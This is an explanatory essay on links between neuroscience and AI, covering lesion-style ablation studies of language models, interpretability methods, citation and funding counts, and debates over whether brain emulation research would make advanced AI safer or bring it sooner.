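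### Lesions and localisers

Much of what neurologists know about the brain's organisation came from studying people with lesions, or areas of damage. Someone with damage confined to the language areas may lose much of their language but still be able to do arithmetic. Researchers use a similar method on artificial networks, called ablation, in which they set chosen units to zero.

To find the language areas in a particular person, neuroscientists use a localiser. The person reads sentences and strings of made-up words in a scanner, and the researchers pick out the areas that respond more to the sentences. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same test to language models:

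1. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
2. They recorded the activity of every unit at the output of each layer. A Llama 3 model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 such units.
3. They ranked the units by how reliably they were more active for sentences.
4. They set the top 1% or fewer to zero and ran three sets of language tests. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of randomly chosen units, three times for each model.

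The table shows the average scores of ten models.

| Share of units removed | Score without language units, % | Score without random units, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 0.125% | 61.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.25% | 55.9 | 72.9 |
| 0.5% | 47.8 | 72.5 |
| 1% | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing the top 1% of units lowered scores by 28.5 points, compared with 2.4 for random units. On one of the tests, where a model chooses the grammatical sentence from a pair, six of the ten models fell to 49–56%, close to guessing. The damaged Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

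The localiser clearly finds units that matter, but they may not be specific to language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't do any task presented in words, whereas people with damaged language areas can often still reason. Random units are also a weak control, since the selected units may just be more active than most. The language units predicted recordings from people's language areas better than random units did, but only in small sets. With 1% of the units, the difference was no longer significant. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) also describes the view of the brain's language areas behind the localiser as somewhat controversial.

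Localisers for other abilities gave mixed results. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, and for theory of mind units, which handle the understanding of what other people believe, by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found evidence of specialised reasoning units in only three of the ten models and of specialised theory of mind units in only four. In one Qwen model, removing the "theory of mind" units lowered the score on a test of that ability from 70.6% to 66.8%, while removing random units lowered it to 53.5%.

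Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, followed this up with 16 models, some of them several times larger than any in the first study. As controls, they removed either random units or, as a tougher comparison, the units that were least active during the task. Removing the most active units did not hurt performance significantly more than the controls did on any of the six tests. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units hurt performance the most. Removing the units found by the arithmetic localiser even hurt theory-of-mind performance more than removing those found by the theory-of-mind localiser.

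Martin Schrimpf helped supervise both studies. In slides for a September 2025 talk, he wrote that neuroscience has found "very effective ways of identifying network function" that apply to AI. The evidence supports this for language, and perhaps for grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares grammatical with ungrammatical sentences and finds that different kinds of agreement rely on the same units. These experiments do not support the claim for reasoning or social understanding.

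### The microprocessor test

Nobody fully understands how a brain or a language model works, so a wrong conclusion about either can go unnoticed. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers do understand fully. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early Apple and Atari machines, and studied 3,510 of its transistors. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

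For the lesion test, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damage to 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and damage to 1,565 had no effect. Another 186 transistors each stopped only one game. A careless researcher could conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors, but these transistors carry out simple steps, such as parts of an addition, that any program might need. The other methods also found patterns that were either misleading or not very informative:

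| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types | The chip has one physical type |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the picture | Some respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting it |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator (a store for results) doesn't affect the other registers | It does |
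| Reducing all the activity to six components | Some match the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they explain little about how the chip computes |

None of the methods revealed that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it and sends numbers to an arithmetic unit, or that this unit contains adders made of logic gates. More data would not have helped, because Jonas and Kording already had the complete wiring and the state of every transistor. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled exactly which instruction the chip was running, and that knowing processors contain adders would have helped. They also accept that a brain differs from a chip in many ways. A language model does too, but a "theory of mind" unit that a localiser finds could easily have a more general function, as the *Donkey Kong* transistors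 did.

### Using full access to catch mistakes

The main reply to this warning is that AI researchers can do experiments that neuroscientists can't. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* points out that they can read every weight and activation without noise, try any input and edit the network as they like. Jonas and Kording also had full access to their chip, so access alone is not enough. But they used only three games, and each game uses many parts of the chip at once. Someone studying a language model can choose inputs that differ in a single respect.

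Activation patching tests what information the activity inside a model carries. Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome" and the same sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". A researcher runs the Colosseum sentence again but replaces the activity at one point in the network with the activity recorded there during the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activity carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. The researcher can repeat the swap at other points and with other landmarks to check that the result isn't limited to one sentence.

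The failures of localisers and sparse autoencoders are evidence for this reply. Jamaa and colleagues could remove 15 different random sets of units from each model, then restore them and remove the least active units instead, which nobody could do with a patient. Korznikov and colleagues could train partly random autoencoders on the same activity as normal ones. In both cases, the extra controls revealed a problem that earlier tests had missed.

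These checks are better at ruling out wrong explanations than at finding the right one. Researchers also don't always run them. Kantamneni and colleagues found that most earlier work on sparse autoencoders had relied on indirect measures such as reconstruction error.

### From AI models back to the brain

Neuroscientists have begun to use the new versions of these tools. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder inside POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings from the visual cortex of 256 mice. The autoencoder is meant to break the model's activity into features a person can interpret, which is otherwise hard because brain recordings have no equivalent of words.

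*Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to representational alignment, using features from language models to predict the fMRI responses of eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. An ordinary similarity score shows only how well a model predicts activity in a brain area, while separate features could show which kinds of meaning the prediction depends on. These features need the same controls as any other language-model predictor of brain activity.

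A feature in POYO+, as in any digital twin, might also have no counterpart in the mouse. Researchers can switch the feature off in the model and see the effect at once. To test it in a mouse, they would have to control the right neurons, for example by making them sensitive to light and shining patterns onto them. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, such techniques have seen only limited use.

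## Counts of papers, people and money: is the coupling getting stronger?

Sparse coding went from vision research to AI and has now returned to neuroscience, but one example is little evidence of how much the fields exchange overall. Counts of papers, people and money cover more of that exchange, although they measure its volume and not its usefulness.

These counts are also easy to misread. Suppose 100 papers a year combine the two fields, and each field publishes 1,000 papers a year. Some years later there are 200 joint papers, but neuroscience publishes 1,200 papers and machine learning 4,000. Joint papers have risen from 10% to 17% of neuroscience papers and fallen from 10% to 5% of machine learning papers. A chart of joint papers alone would suggest that both fields had moved closer together.

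### AI in neuroscience journals

Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, searched 421 neuroscience journals from 1970 to 2019 for papers with an AI-related term in the title or abstract. They kept only papers with at least ten references and ten citations, which left 26,374 AI papers (3% of the total) and 829,317 others. The AI share levelled off around 1995, grew quickly from 2007 and reached about 10% by 2019.

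To measure integration, the team ranked the disciplines cited each year by AI papers and by non-AI papers, then scored the similarity of the two rankings from 0 (no disciplines in common) to 1 (identical). The score rose almost steadily over the five decades. The disciplines that cite the two groups have also become more similar since 1988. AI papers still cite computer science, statistics and engineering more heavily, while non-AI papers cite more biomedical research.

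Researchers have mixed across fields less than their references have. Of 886,074 authors with at least three papers, about a fifth had published something on AI, but only 5,400 had done so in at least half of their papers. Most of those 5,400 came from computer science and engineering. Fontaine and colleagues counted how often AI authors wrote papers with non-AI authors and compared this with shuffled networks, in which everyone kept the same number of co-authors but had different ones. These collaborations were less frequent than chance would predict throughout the period, and the gap widened until about 2015, then began to narrow.

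Fontaine (2025), in *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, asked how far AI papers spread after publication. The study covers 855,691 papers, exactly the sum of the two groups above. The two studies therefore use the same dataset, so neither can independently confirm the other.

A language model turned each paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, and a second program flattened these into a position on a two-dimensional map, where papers with similar vocabulary lie close together. Fontaine then measured how widely a paper's citations were scattered:

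spread = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n) ÷ d_max

Each d is the distance from the paper to one of the n papers that cite it, and d_max is the distance to the farthest paper on the map. If three papers cite it from distances of 1, 2 and 2, and the farthest paper is 10 away, the spread is √(9/3) ÷ 10 ≈ 0.17.

Since the 1990s, AI papers have mostly had a smaller spread than other papers, and their spread fell sharply between 2014 and 2016, when the use of deep learning was growing quickly elsewhere in science. Four of the map's nine regions, mainly those for neurological disorders and the mathematics of neural networks, hold 59% of the AI papers. Fontaine concludes that each subfield mostly uses the AI work it produces and passes little on to the others.

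That may be right, but the map is imprecise. Flattening it preserved, on average, only about 11 of each paper's 100 nearest neighbours, though papers on related subjects mostly stayed in the same area. A map made of titles and abstracts can also miss successful tools. A laboratory that tracks its mice with DeepLabCut may mention the program only in its methods section, and neither study would count that paper as AI. Both studies also stop by 2020, before most of the digital twins, speech decoders and large connectomes.

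### Newer counts, and what inflates them

More recent figures depend heavily on the search terms. The Transmitter's *Track major trends in neuroscience* draws on 345,953 abstracts from leading journals. "Deep learning" first appeared among its terms in 2014 and was in 1.5% of the abstracts from 2024, according to The Transmitter's *Putting 50 years of neuroscience on the map*. Alzheimer's disease, the most common topic, appeared in 6.2%.

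The 1.5% is consistent with Fontaine and colleagues' 10%, because they used a long list of AI terms and a broader set of journals. Some of those journals have little to do with brains. The one with the highest share of AI papers, *Evolutionary Intelligence*, is about optimisation methods. About a third of the AI papers appeared in 23 of the 421 journals.

The phrase "neural network" is also ambiguous, since neuroscientists use it for networks of living cells. *Deep Learning in Science* (2020) avoids this problem by using specific terms, such as "artificial neural network" and "convolutional neural network". A search for "neural network" alone will count ordinary neuroscience as AI. The error will be largest in the years before deep learning, which makes later growth look smaller than it was.

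The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts English-language articles that combine AI and neuroscience. The world total for 2019–2024, estimated from ETO's country shares, is about 16,700 articles.

| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Growth, 2019–2024 | Citations per article |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3,993 | 254% | 13.4 |
| United States | 2,868 | 57% | 25.6 |
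| China | 2,839 | 144% | 22.8 |
| United Kingdom | 834 | 90% | 31.2 |
| Germany | 543 | 109% | 28.0 |

These growth rates look less impressive next to that of AI publishing as a whole. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, rose 128% between 2020 and 2025, from 9,467 to 21,575, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Submissions to ICLR, a rival conference, rose from 11,603 to 19,525 in a single year (ICLR, 2026). The comparison is loose because submissions aren't the same as published articles. But American work combining AI and neuroscience has grown less than half as fast as NeurIPS submissions, so it has probably become a smaller part of AI research even while growing in absolute terms. Its growth also needs to be compared with that of neuroscience as a whole. *Quantitative Analysis of Artificial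 Intelligence Integration in Neuroscience* (2025) describes one way to do this, by running a second search for neuroscience papers in general.

Much of ETO's total is probably medical imaging. The company with the most articles is United Imaging Healthcare, a Chinese scanner maker, with 52, while DeepMind has nine. A program that finds tumours in brain scans is a useful transfer from AI to medicine, but it doesn't require or produce a theory of how brains work. Thousands of such articles can make a change in basic research hard to see in the total, because even the male fly connectome will add only a handful of papers to any count.

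### Neuroscience in machine-learning papers

No published figure reliably measures the share of machine-learning references that go to neuroscience, or how that share has changed. Renato Duarte's analysis of citations between the two fields comes closest. Other evidence mostly points to a small and shrinking share.

*We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) examined 3.1 million citations from about 77,000 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. Computer science received 81.8% of the citations, linguistics 7.6%, mathematics 2.8% and psychology 2.6%. Neuroscience is not one of the database's 23 broad fields, so brain research is spread across psychology, biology and medicine.

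Wahle and colleagues also calculated a diversity score, where each p is the share of citations that goes to one field:

diversity = 1 − Σp²

If every citation went to computer science, the score would be 0. The shares above give about 1 − (0.818² + 0.076² + 0.028² + 0.026²) ≈ 0.32. The score fell from 0.58 for papers from 1980 to 0.31 by 2022, the lowest on record. Psychology's share of the citations outside computer science has grown, but those citations make up a much smaller part of the total than in 1990.

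*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019), an older study that covers AI more broadly, found that modern AI papers cite mathematics and computer science most. The project's web page lists a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science" among the main trends. Psychology isn't neuroscience, but the accounts that credit brain research with the most influence on AI include it, so the decline weakens those accounts too.

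*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent count and covers 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. About 30% of machine learning's citations to outside fields went to statistical disciplines. The paper lists cognitive neuroscience among the main outside sources only for language research, and gives no percentage for it. The variety of fields that papers cite has barely changed since 2000.

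The field labels in that study may be unreliable. Li and colleagues trace over 40% of computer vision's outside sources to engineering fields such as computational mechanics and aerospace engineering. Vision researchers probably don't draw on those fields that heavily, so the database may be mislabeling papers. If so, it could also file an article on artificial neural networks under neuroscience.

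Co-citation can't replace the missing count, because it doesn't show which field is using the other's work. Two papers are co-cited when a third paper lists both, and researchers often use this to map which subjects belong together. If a neuroscientist cites Hubel and Wiesel alongside a paper on convolutional networks, the mapped link between vision research and machine learning gets stronger, even though no machine-learning researcher has used any neuroscience in the process. A rise in co-citation could therefore come entirely from neuroscientists adopting AI tools.

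A better measure would list the advances that contributed most to current AI models and record where each came from. Nobody has produced such a list with agreed rules, and disputes like Gershman's with the defenders of neuroscience show how hard it would be to agree on the rules.

Surveys are no substitute either, because they record expectations. In one survey of language researchers, about 60% expected linguistics or cognitive science to inspire one of the field's top five results by 2030, according to a comment under the LessWrong post *AI researchers announce NeuroAI agenda*. Neuroscientists have more direct experience of AI's effect on their own field. They often chose AI and deep learning when asked to name the most transformative tools of the past five years, according to The Transmitter's *Machine learning* page.

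### Where the money goes

American public funding for new brain-research tools has fallen. Congress gave the NIH BRAIN Initiative $680 million in 2023, $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025, a cut of more than half in two years. The budget fell because special funding under a 2016 law declined, and that money runs out after the 2026 budget year. The NIH as a whole spends far more on neuroscience, but most of that goes to research on disease.

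Philanthropists and investors have put in substantial sums, though for different purposes:

| Funder or company | Purpose | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH BRAIN Initiative, 2023 | Connectomics, including work towards a mouse brain | $150 million over 5 years | $30 million |
| Howard Hughes Medical Institute, 2024 | AI for biology, based at Janelia | $500 million over 10 years | $50 million |
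| Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, 2021 | Harvard's Kempner Institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence | $500 million over 15 years | $33 million |
| US National Science Foundation, 2023 | An institute at Columbia linking neuroscience and AI | $20 million over 5 years | $4 million |
| Neuralink, 2025 | Brain implants | $650 million from investors | One funding round |
| Synchron, 2025 | Brain implants | $200 million from investors | One funding round |
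| Merge Labs, 2026 | Brain–computer interfaces | About $250 million from investors, including OpenAI | One funding round |

Only the Harvard and Columbia institutes explicitly aim to move ideas in both directions, and together they average under $40 million a year. The implant companies use machine learning to read brain signals, so their money mainly strengthens the flow from AI to neuroscience. Google has supported a connectomics team for over a decade but has not published the team's budget. Companies that hope to emulate whole brains, such as Eon Systems, are much smaller than the implant makers.

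All of this is tiny compared with spending on AI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, much of it for AI data centres. That is about 1,200 times the BRAIN Initiative's budget for the year. Chips and buildings aren't research, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in scientific effort. But if only 1% of that money had gone to research on new methods, that research would still have received 12 times the initiative's budget.

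### An exchange or a one-way flow?

Many people in the field see a growing exchange. The Transmitter's essay on NeuroAI describes a positive feedback loop that has sped up progress on both sides, and the introduction to Middlebrooks' interview with Zador describes a "virtuous circle". This view has some institutional support. The NIH BRAIN Initiative expects NeuroAI to bring laboratories, federal agencies and companies into closer collaboration, and universities have set up joint institutes. AI is also making available brain maps and recordings that earlier engineers could not consult, which could start a new round of borrowing from neuroscience.

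The alternative is that neuroscience depends more on AI every year while AI depends less on neuroscience. In a panel discussion reported by Stanford's neuroscience institute, the speakers disagreed about whether brain research would inspire future AI but agreed that AI tools would bring huge progress in neuroscience. Even Zador and colleagues, who advocate closer ties, call the fields only loosely connected in their 2026 workshop paper and ask for a new generation of researchers trained in both.

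The counts favour the view that influence runs one way, from AI to neuroscience. The share of neuroscience papers that use AI rose for more than a decade, and implant companies are raising hundreds of millions of dollars for products that rely on it. No comparable evidence has turned up for influence in the other direction, and the best proxies show that AI papers mostly cite other AI papers and mathematics. The evidence that neuroscience is using AI more is good, but the evidence that AI is using neuroscience less is indirect and comes mainly from language research and psychology.

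Counts would also be slow to show the kind of contribution advocates hope for. In 1980, Fukushima's neocognitron was one paper among thousands, and citation counts that year would not have singled it out. A single borrowed idea could matter more than all the articles in ETO's table, so the counts are better evidence about the current exchange between the fields than about what neuroscience might still contribute.

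## Strategic arguments: should brain research be sped up for the sake of safety?

Some researchers and funders want to speed up brain research because they hope it will make advanced AI safer. Others fear that it will bring dangerous AI sooner. Both views depend on how much AI takes from neuroscience. If it takes little, as the citation counts suggest, then brain research probably won't do much to hasten AI or make it safer.

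The debate is mostly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the thinking people can do, and the risk that people lose control of it. "Alignment" here means value alignment, not similarity to the brain.

### Differential development

The idea of influencing the order in which technologies arrive goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he recommended differential development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. *Differential technology development*, a 2022 working paper by Sandbrink and colleagues, recommends it as a general principle for governments and others who can affect the timing of new technologies. A protective technology can make a dangerous one less risky or replace it, as low-emission energy can replace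 fossil fuels.

Energy is an easy case because a solar panel doesn't help anyone build a coal plant. The principle is harder to apply when two technologies share inputs. Suppose a protective technology is ten years away and a dangerous one is eight years away. If a funder takes three years off a step that only the protective technology needs, the protective technology arrives first, after seven years. If both technologies need that step, the protective one arrives after seven years and the dangerous one after five. The dangerous one still comes first, and everyone has three fewer years to prepare.

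Brain research and AI share some inputs. A good theory of how the cortex learns could help one team simulate a brain and another design a more capable AI system. A funder therefore has to ask how much each project would advance brain simulation and how much it would advance AI.

### A break-even rule

A rough rule can combine these effects. A project lowers the risk of catastrophe on balance if:

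p × s > m × c

Here p is the chance that the project produces something useful in time, and s is how much that would lower the risk. On the other side, m is how many months sooner the project brings AGI, and c is how much each lost month of preparation raises the risk. Both sides are in percentage points, so we can compare them directly.

If p = 5%, s = 1 percentage point and c = 0.1 points per month, the benefit is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 points. Since 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5, the project breaks even if it brings AGI forward by half a month, and does net harm if it brings AGI forward by more. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

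| Change | Longest acceptable speed-up of AGI |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 months (about 15 days) |
| p = 1% | 0.1 months (3 days) |
| p = 20% | 2 months |
| s = 0.1 points | 0.05 months (1.5 days) |
| s = 5 points | 2.5 months |
| c = 0.01 points per month | 5 months |
| c = 0.5 points per month | 0.1 months (3 days) |

Much of the disagreement is about c. Someone who expects disaster unless safety researchers get more time would set it high. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives a reason to set it low. Most people alive today will die within a century, though advanced technology might save some of them. For someone who cares mainly about those people, c could be zero or negative, in which case a speed-up would not count against a project.

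The rule is easy to misuse. The value of p should include only the difference the project makes, because other laboratories might have produced the same result anyway. The value of m has to be an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If a project has a 2% chance of a breakthrough that brings AGI forward by three years, m is 0.02 × 36 = 0.72 months. With the starting values, that project fails the test, even though it has a 98% chance of doing no harm. A project that brings AGI forward also has less time to finish, which lowers p.

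### Emulating brains before building other AI

The most ambitious proposal is whole brain emulation, a simulation of a particular brain detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. The argument for doing this first runs as follows:

1. An accurate emulation of a person would have that person's motives.
2. People have long experience of human motives and know how to judge them, which isn't true of a new kind of AI.
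3. With enough funding, researchers could emulate a human brain before anyone builds AGI by other means.
4. Funding emulation would therefore lower the risk from the arrival of AGI.

*Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that governments would have warning and time to prepare, because researchers would almost certainly emulate a worm before a person.

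Inheriting human motives would not guarantee that an emulation is safe. People can be selfish and cruel, and 80,000 Hours notes that a person's motives might change in a strange digital environment. An emulation could also be accurate enough to do paid work but not to preserve the values of the person it copies, according to *Superintelligence 27*. Once its owner starts to modify it, experience with ordinary people becomes a poor guide to its behavior.

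Emulation might also add a danger without removing the old one, because emulated people or their rivals could then build more capable AI of another kind. Bostrom expected this second step to be safer than building such AI directly, because fast-thinking emulations would be better placed to control it. But even if each step is safer than the direct route, the two together may be riskier. For example, if building AGI directly carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, emulation 4% and the later step 7%, the total risk of the emulation route would be 1 − 0.96 × 0.93 ≈ 10.7%.

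The order of events within emulation research may matter too. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggested, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulated people at the start. Both conclusions depend on computer security. If thieves could easily steal computing time, emulation would be more likely to upset the balance of power between countries, and openly published software might increase that risk.

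Computing power still limits emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. The world's AI chips at the end of 2026 are equivalent to roughly 40 million H100s, enough for 2,000 emulations if used for nothing else, and the same calculation gives 5,000 emulations a year later. Each year of delay therefore makes a sudden arrival somewhat more likely, which supports Eckersley and Sandberg's point. This would matter only if emulation could come first.

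### The timetables

Human brain emulation almost certainly can't arrive before AGI without a long slowdown in AI. On 25 November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg. Minimal AGI is roughly a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons expects the first convincing emulation of a mouse brain in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and of a human brain by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Those dates assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons.

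Connectomes should come sooner than emulations, though forecasts vary. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies the possibility of brain-like AI, wrote in 2023 that it wasn't crazy to hope for a complete human connectome in the 2030s. By 2026, Byrnes described a bare-bones map arriving in 2040, or in 2050 or later if money or technology fell short.

| Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
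| "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 | Legg |
| Mouse connectome | 2029, as a developer's target | Payne |
| Mouse connectome | Around 2040 | Asimov Press |
| Mouse emulation | 2030s, or up to ten years later | Schons |
| Human connectome | 2040, or 2050 and later | Byrnes |
| Human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | Schons |

Legg could easily be wrong, but even if AGI took ten years longer than he expects, it would still arrive about a decade before Schons's date for a human emulation. The only event in the table with much chance of happening before AGI is a mouse connectome, which is a map of the wiring in a mouse's brain and far short of a human emulation.

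AI could shorten the schedule for brain research, as it already has in the tracing of neurons. Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole process, because much of the work consists of handling tissue. The memo makes the same point about the period after AGI. An advanced AI system could take over the tracing and design better experiments, but neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature, and technicians would still have to stain, slice or expand the brain and image it. The memo's steps and times are:

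1. Work out the rules by which neurons respond and change: 3 to 12 months.
2. Scan and emulate at least one mouse, and check its behaviour: 2 to 4 months.
3. Scan a human brain and build the emulation: 2 to 4 months.

These have to happen mostly in sequence, so they add up to between 7 and 20 months. They would take 7 months if nearly everything worked the first time and someone spent around $10 billion to run the human scan on thousands of machines at once. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later discovered it had missed a crucial molecule would need another brain.

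### Would an emulation be any use by then?

The hardest step in emulating a brain may be working out how neurons change. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds within milliseconds, but not how its connections change over hours and days. Most existing simulations therefore keep the connections fixed. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an emulation with fixed connections could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble the original person after long exposure to a drug, recognisable but with altered emotions and personality. That would undermine the argument for emulation, which relies on the copy keeping the original person's motives.

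By the memo's estimate, emulations would also be too expensive for ordinary work. At $2 an hour for each chip, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour. An emulation might run at up to five times human speed, which would lower the cost to $8,000 per hour of human thought. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, and AI systems would cost even less. The remaining case for emulation is that some task needs a particular trusted person, but the memo expresses doubt that a copied person in such extreme circumstances would be more trustworthy than a well-tested AI system.

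From this the memo estimates what a funder would get for $100 million spent before AGI. It considers only a world in which governments agree to halt AI development after AGI arrives, since emulations would otherwise be too late. The steps are:

- There is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety at all, and a 10% chance that the world could agree on a moratorium in that case, which makes 1%.
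- The money brings emulation forward by about 0.3 months. That raises the chance of finishing before the moratorium collapses by 0.3 percentage points.
- Finishing in time lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 10 percentage points.

0.01 × 0.003 × 10 = 0.0003 percentage points

A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so this is 0.03 basis points for $100 million, or the headline rate of 0.3 per billion dollars. In a footnote, this rate becomes a risk reduction of 0.003 percentage points for a $1 billion investment. The conversion is correct, but the rate holds only for a budget of $100 million, because larger sums have less effect per dollar. The memo's own table gives 0.05 basis points for $1 billion, or 0.0005 percentage points, a sixth of the footnote's figure. For $10 million, the rate is 1.5 basis points per billion dollars, five times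 the headline rate.

Most of these inputs are guesses. Raising both 10% chances to 30% would multiply the result by nine. The memo also leaves out medical benefits and longer-term uses of emulations.

The memo separately estimates that the same $100 million would bring AGI forward by about 0.8 days. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for 3% of AI progress and that the money equals about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives about 0.2% of a year. One table labels this as days "per year of AI timeline", but the length of the timeline cancels out of the calculation, so 0.8 days is the total.

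The memo calls this acceleration negligible, which is true relative to a timeline of several years but not relative to the project's benefit. Under the break-even rule, with c at 0.1 points per month, speeding up AGI by 0.8 days (0.026 months) adds 0.0026 points of risk. That is about nine times the 0.0003 points that the project removes. Even with the memo's lowest estimate of 0.2 days, the harm would be about twice the benefit. The project would reduce risk overall only if a month's delay to AGI were worth less than about 0.01 points. However, the memo's 3% is an average, and its single most likely value for neuroscience's contribution is zero, in which case the project would add no risk and have almost no benefit.

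### The argument that emulation research does net harm

The memo based its 3% partly on how little AI has taken from neuroscience in the past. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, another 2026 essay, argues that a serious attempt at emulation would produce much more for AI developers to use. The essay would welcome a finished emulation. Its objection is to what researchers would produce on the way:

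1. A human emulation needs many components, and some are far harder to get than others.
2. Researchers will therefore have working partial emulations long before they have a complete one.
3. AI developers could take those parts, enlarge them and train them to make more powerful systems.
4. Only a nearly complete emulation would have human motives.
5. Most projects that make real progress will stop partway, so they will raise the risk from AI without delivering the benefit.

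In the essay, a partial emulation is anything that reproduces some part of what makes brains powerful, even if it can't talk or think. A simulation of a single neuron that stays accurate over long periods would count. On this view, solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problem does harm.

Machine learning makes the problem worse. When recordings don't show how part of the brain works, a team can train a network to fill the gap until the whole system performs well. But it is much easier to train for performance than for a close match to a human mechanism. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then start behaving less like one, as its artificial parts learned in ways that no person would. The team would also have shown AI developers how to use brain data to build a more capable machine.

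Keeping the work secret until it was complete would in principle prevent the leak, but the essay describes this as implausible for a project that would need many laboratories over many years.

The obvious reply is that brain-inspired designs have so far given AI small gains or none in controlled tests, and developers have made rapid progress without them. The essay answers that neuroscience hasn't yet advanced far enough to offer much worth using. That could be true, but it makes the danger hard to assess, because evidence that AI has gained little from neuroscience, however much there is, would be consistent with it.

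Another reply is that AI companies are advancing so quickly that leaks from brain research would make little difference. The essay's defenders answer that if a brain contains nothing that AI lacks, it is hard to see how an emulated person could help protect the world from AI. If it does contain something important, AI companies might learn it from a partial emulation. This argument works against people who want emulations for their superior intelligence. It is weaker if the aim is an adviser whose motives people can trust, because trustworthy motives are of no obvious help to a company that wants a more capable model.

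The essay also lists cases in which its argument would be wrong. An emulation that copies only a brain's electrical activity and doesn't learn might prove easy to build and useful. AI developers might find partial emulations harder to exploit than the essay expects. Or a company might discover the brain's learning algorithms first, as Flourish is already trying to do with $500 million in funding. An emulation project would then have little left to leak, and finishing it quickly might be worth the risk.

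Partial success could be worse than none, as the essay argues. The argument's weak point is that it includes no estimate of m. With the illustrative values, a project that brings AGI forward by two weeks is about neutral, while one that brings it forward by a year is very harmful. The essay doesn't show which is more likely.

### Judging projects one at a time

Byrnes agrees that a general project to emulate human brains would probably do harm, but supports connectomics because the brain has two parts that work differently. The cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum mostly run large learning algorithms. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain many small circuits for innate drives such as hunger, loneliness and, Byrnes believes, the beginnings of compassion.

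AI developers need good learning algorithms to build AGI, so discoveries about the cortex could bring it sooner. They don't need to understand human drives, such as those behind loneliness. But if someone builds a brain-like AGI, knowing how these drives work could help to give it decent motives. Byrnes therefore wants neuroscientists to understand the drives first and the cortex much later. Most researchers with a talent for algorithms currently start with the cortex.

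A connectome fits this plan because it would reveal more about the hypothalamus and brainstem than about the cortex. The cortex's wiring is mostly the result of learning, like the weights of a trained network, and gives only indirect evidence about the algorithm that produced it. Neuroscientists have also studied small pieces of cortex for decades, so a whole-brain map would add little there. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, the wiring reveals much more about what each circuit does. Byrnes estimates that these regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons and that researchers carefully describe about ten a year. At that rate, the work would take centuries. A map would show researchers which groups to study first, though it wouldn't explain the circuits.

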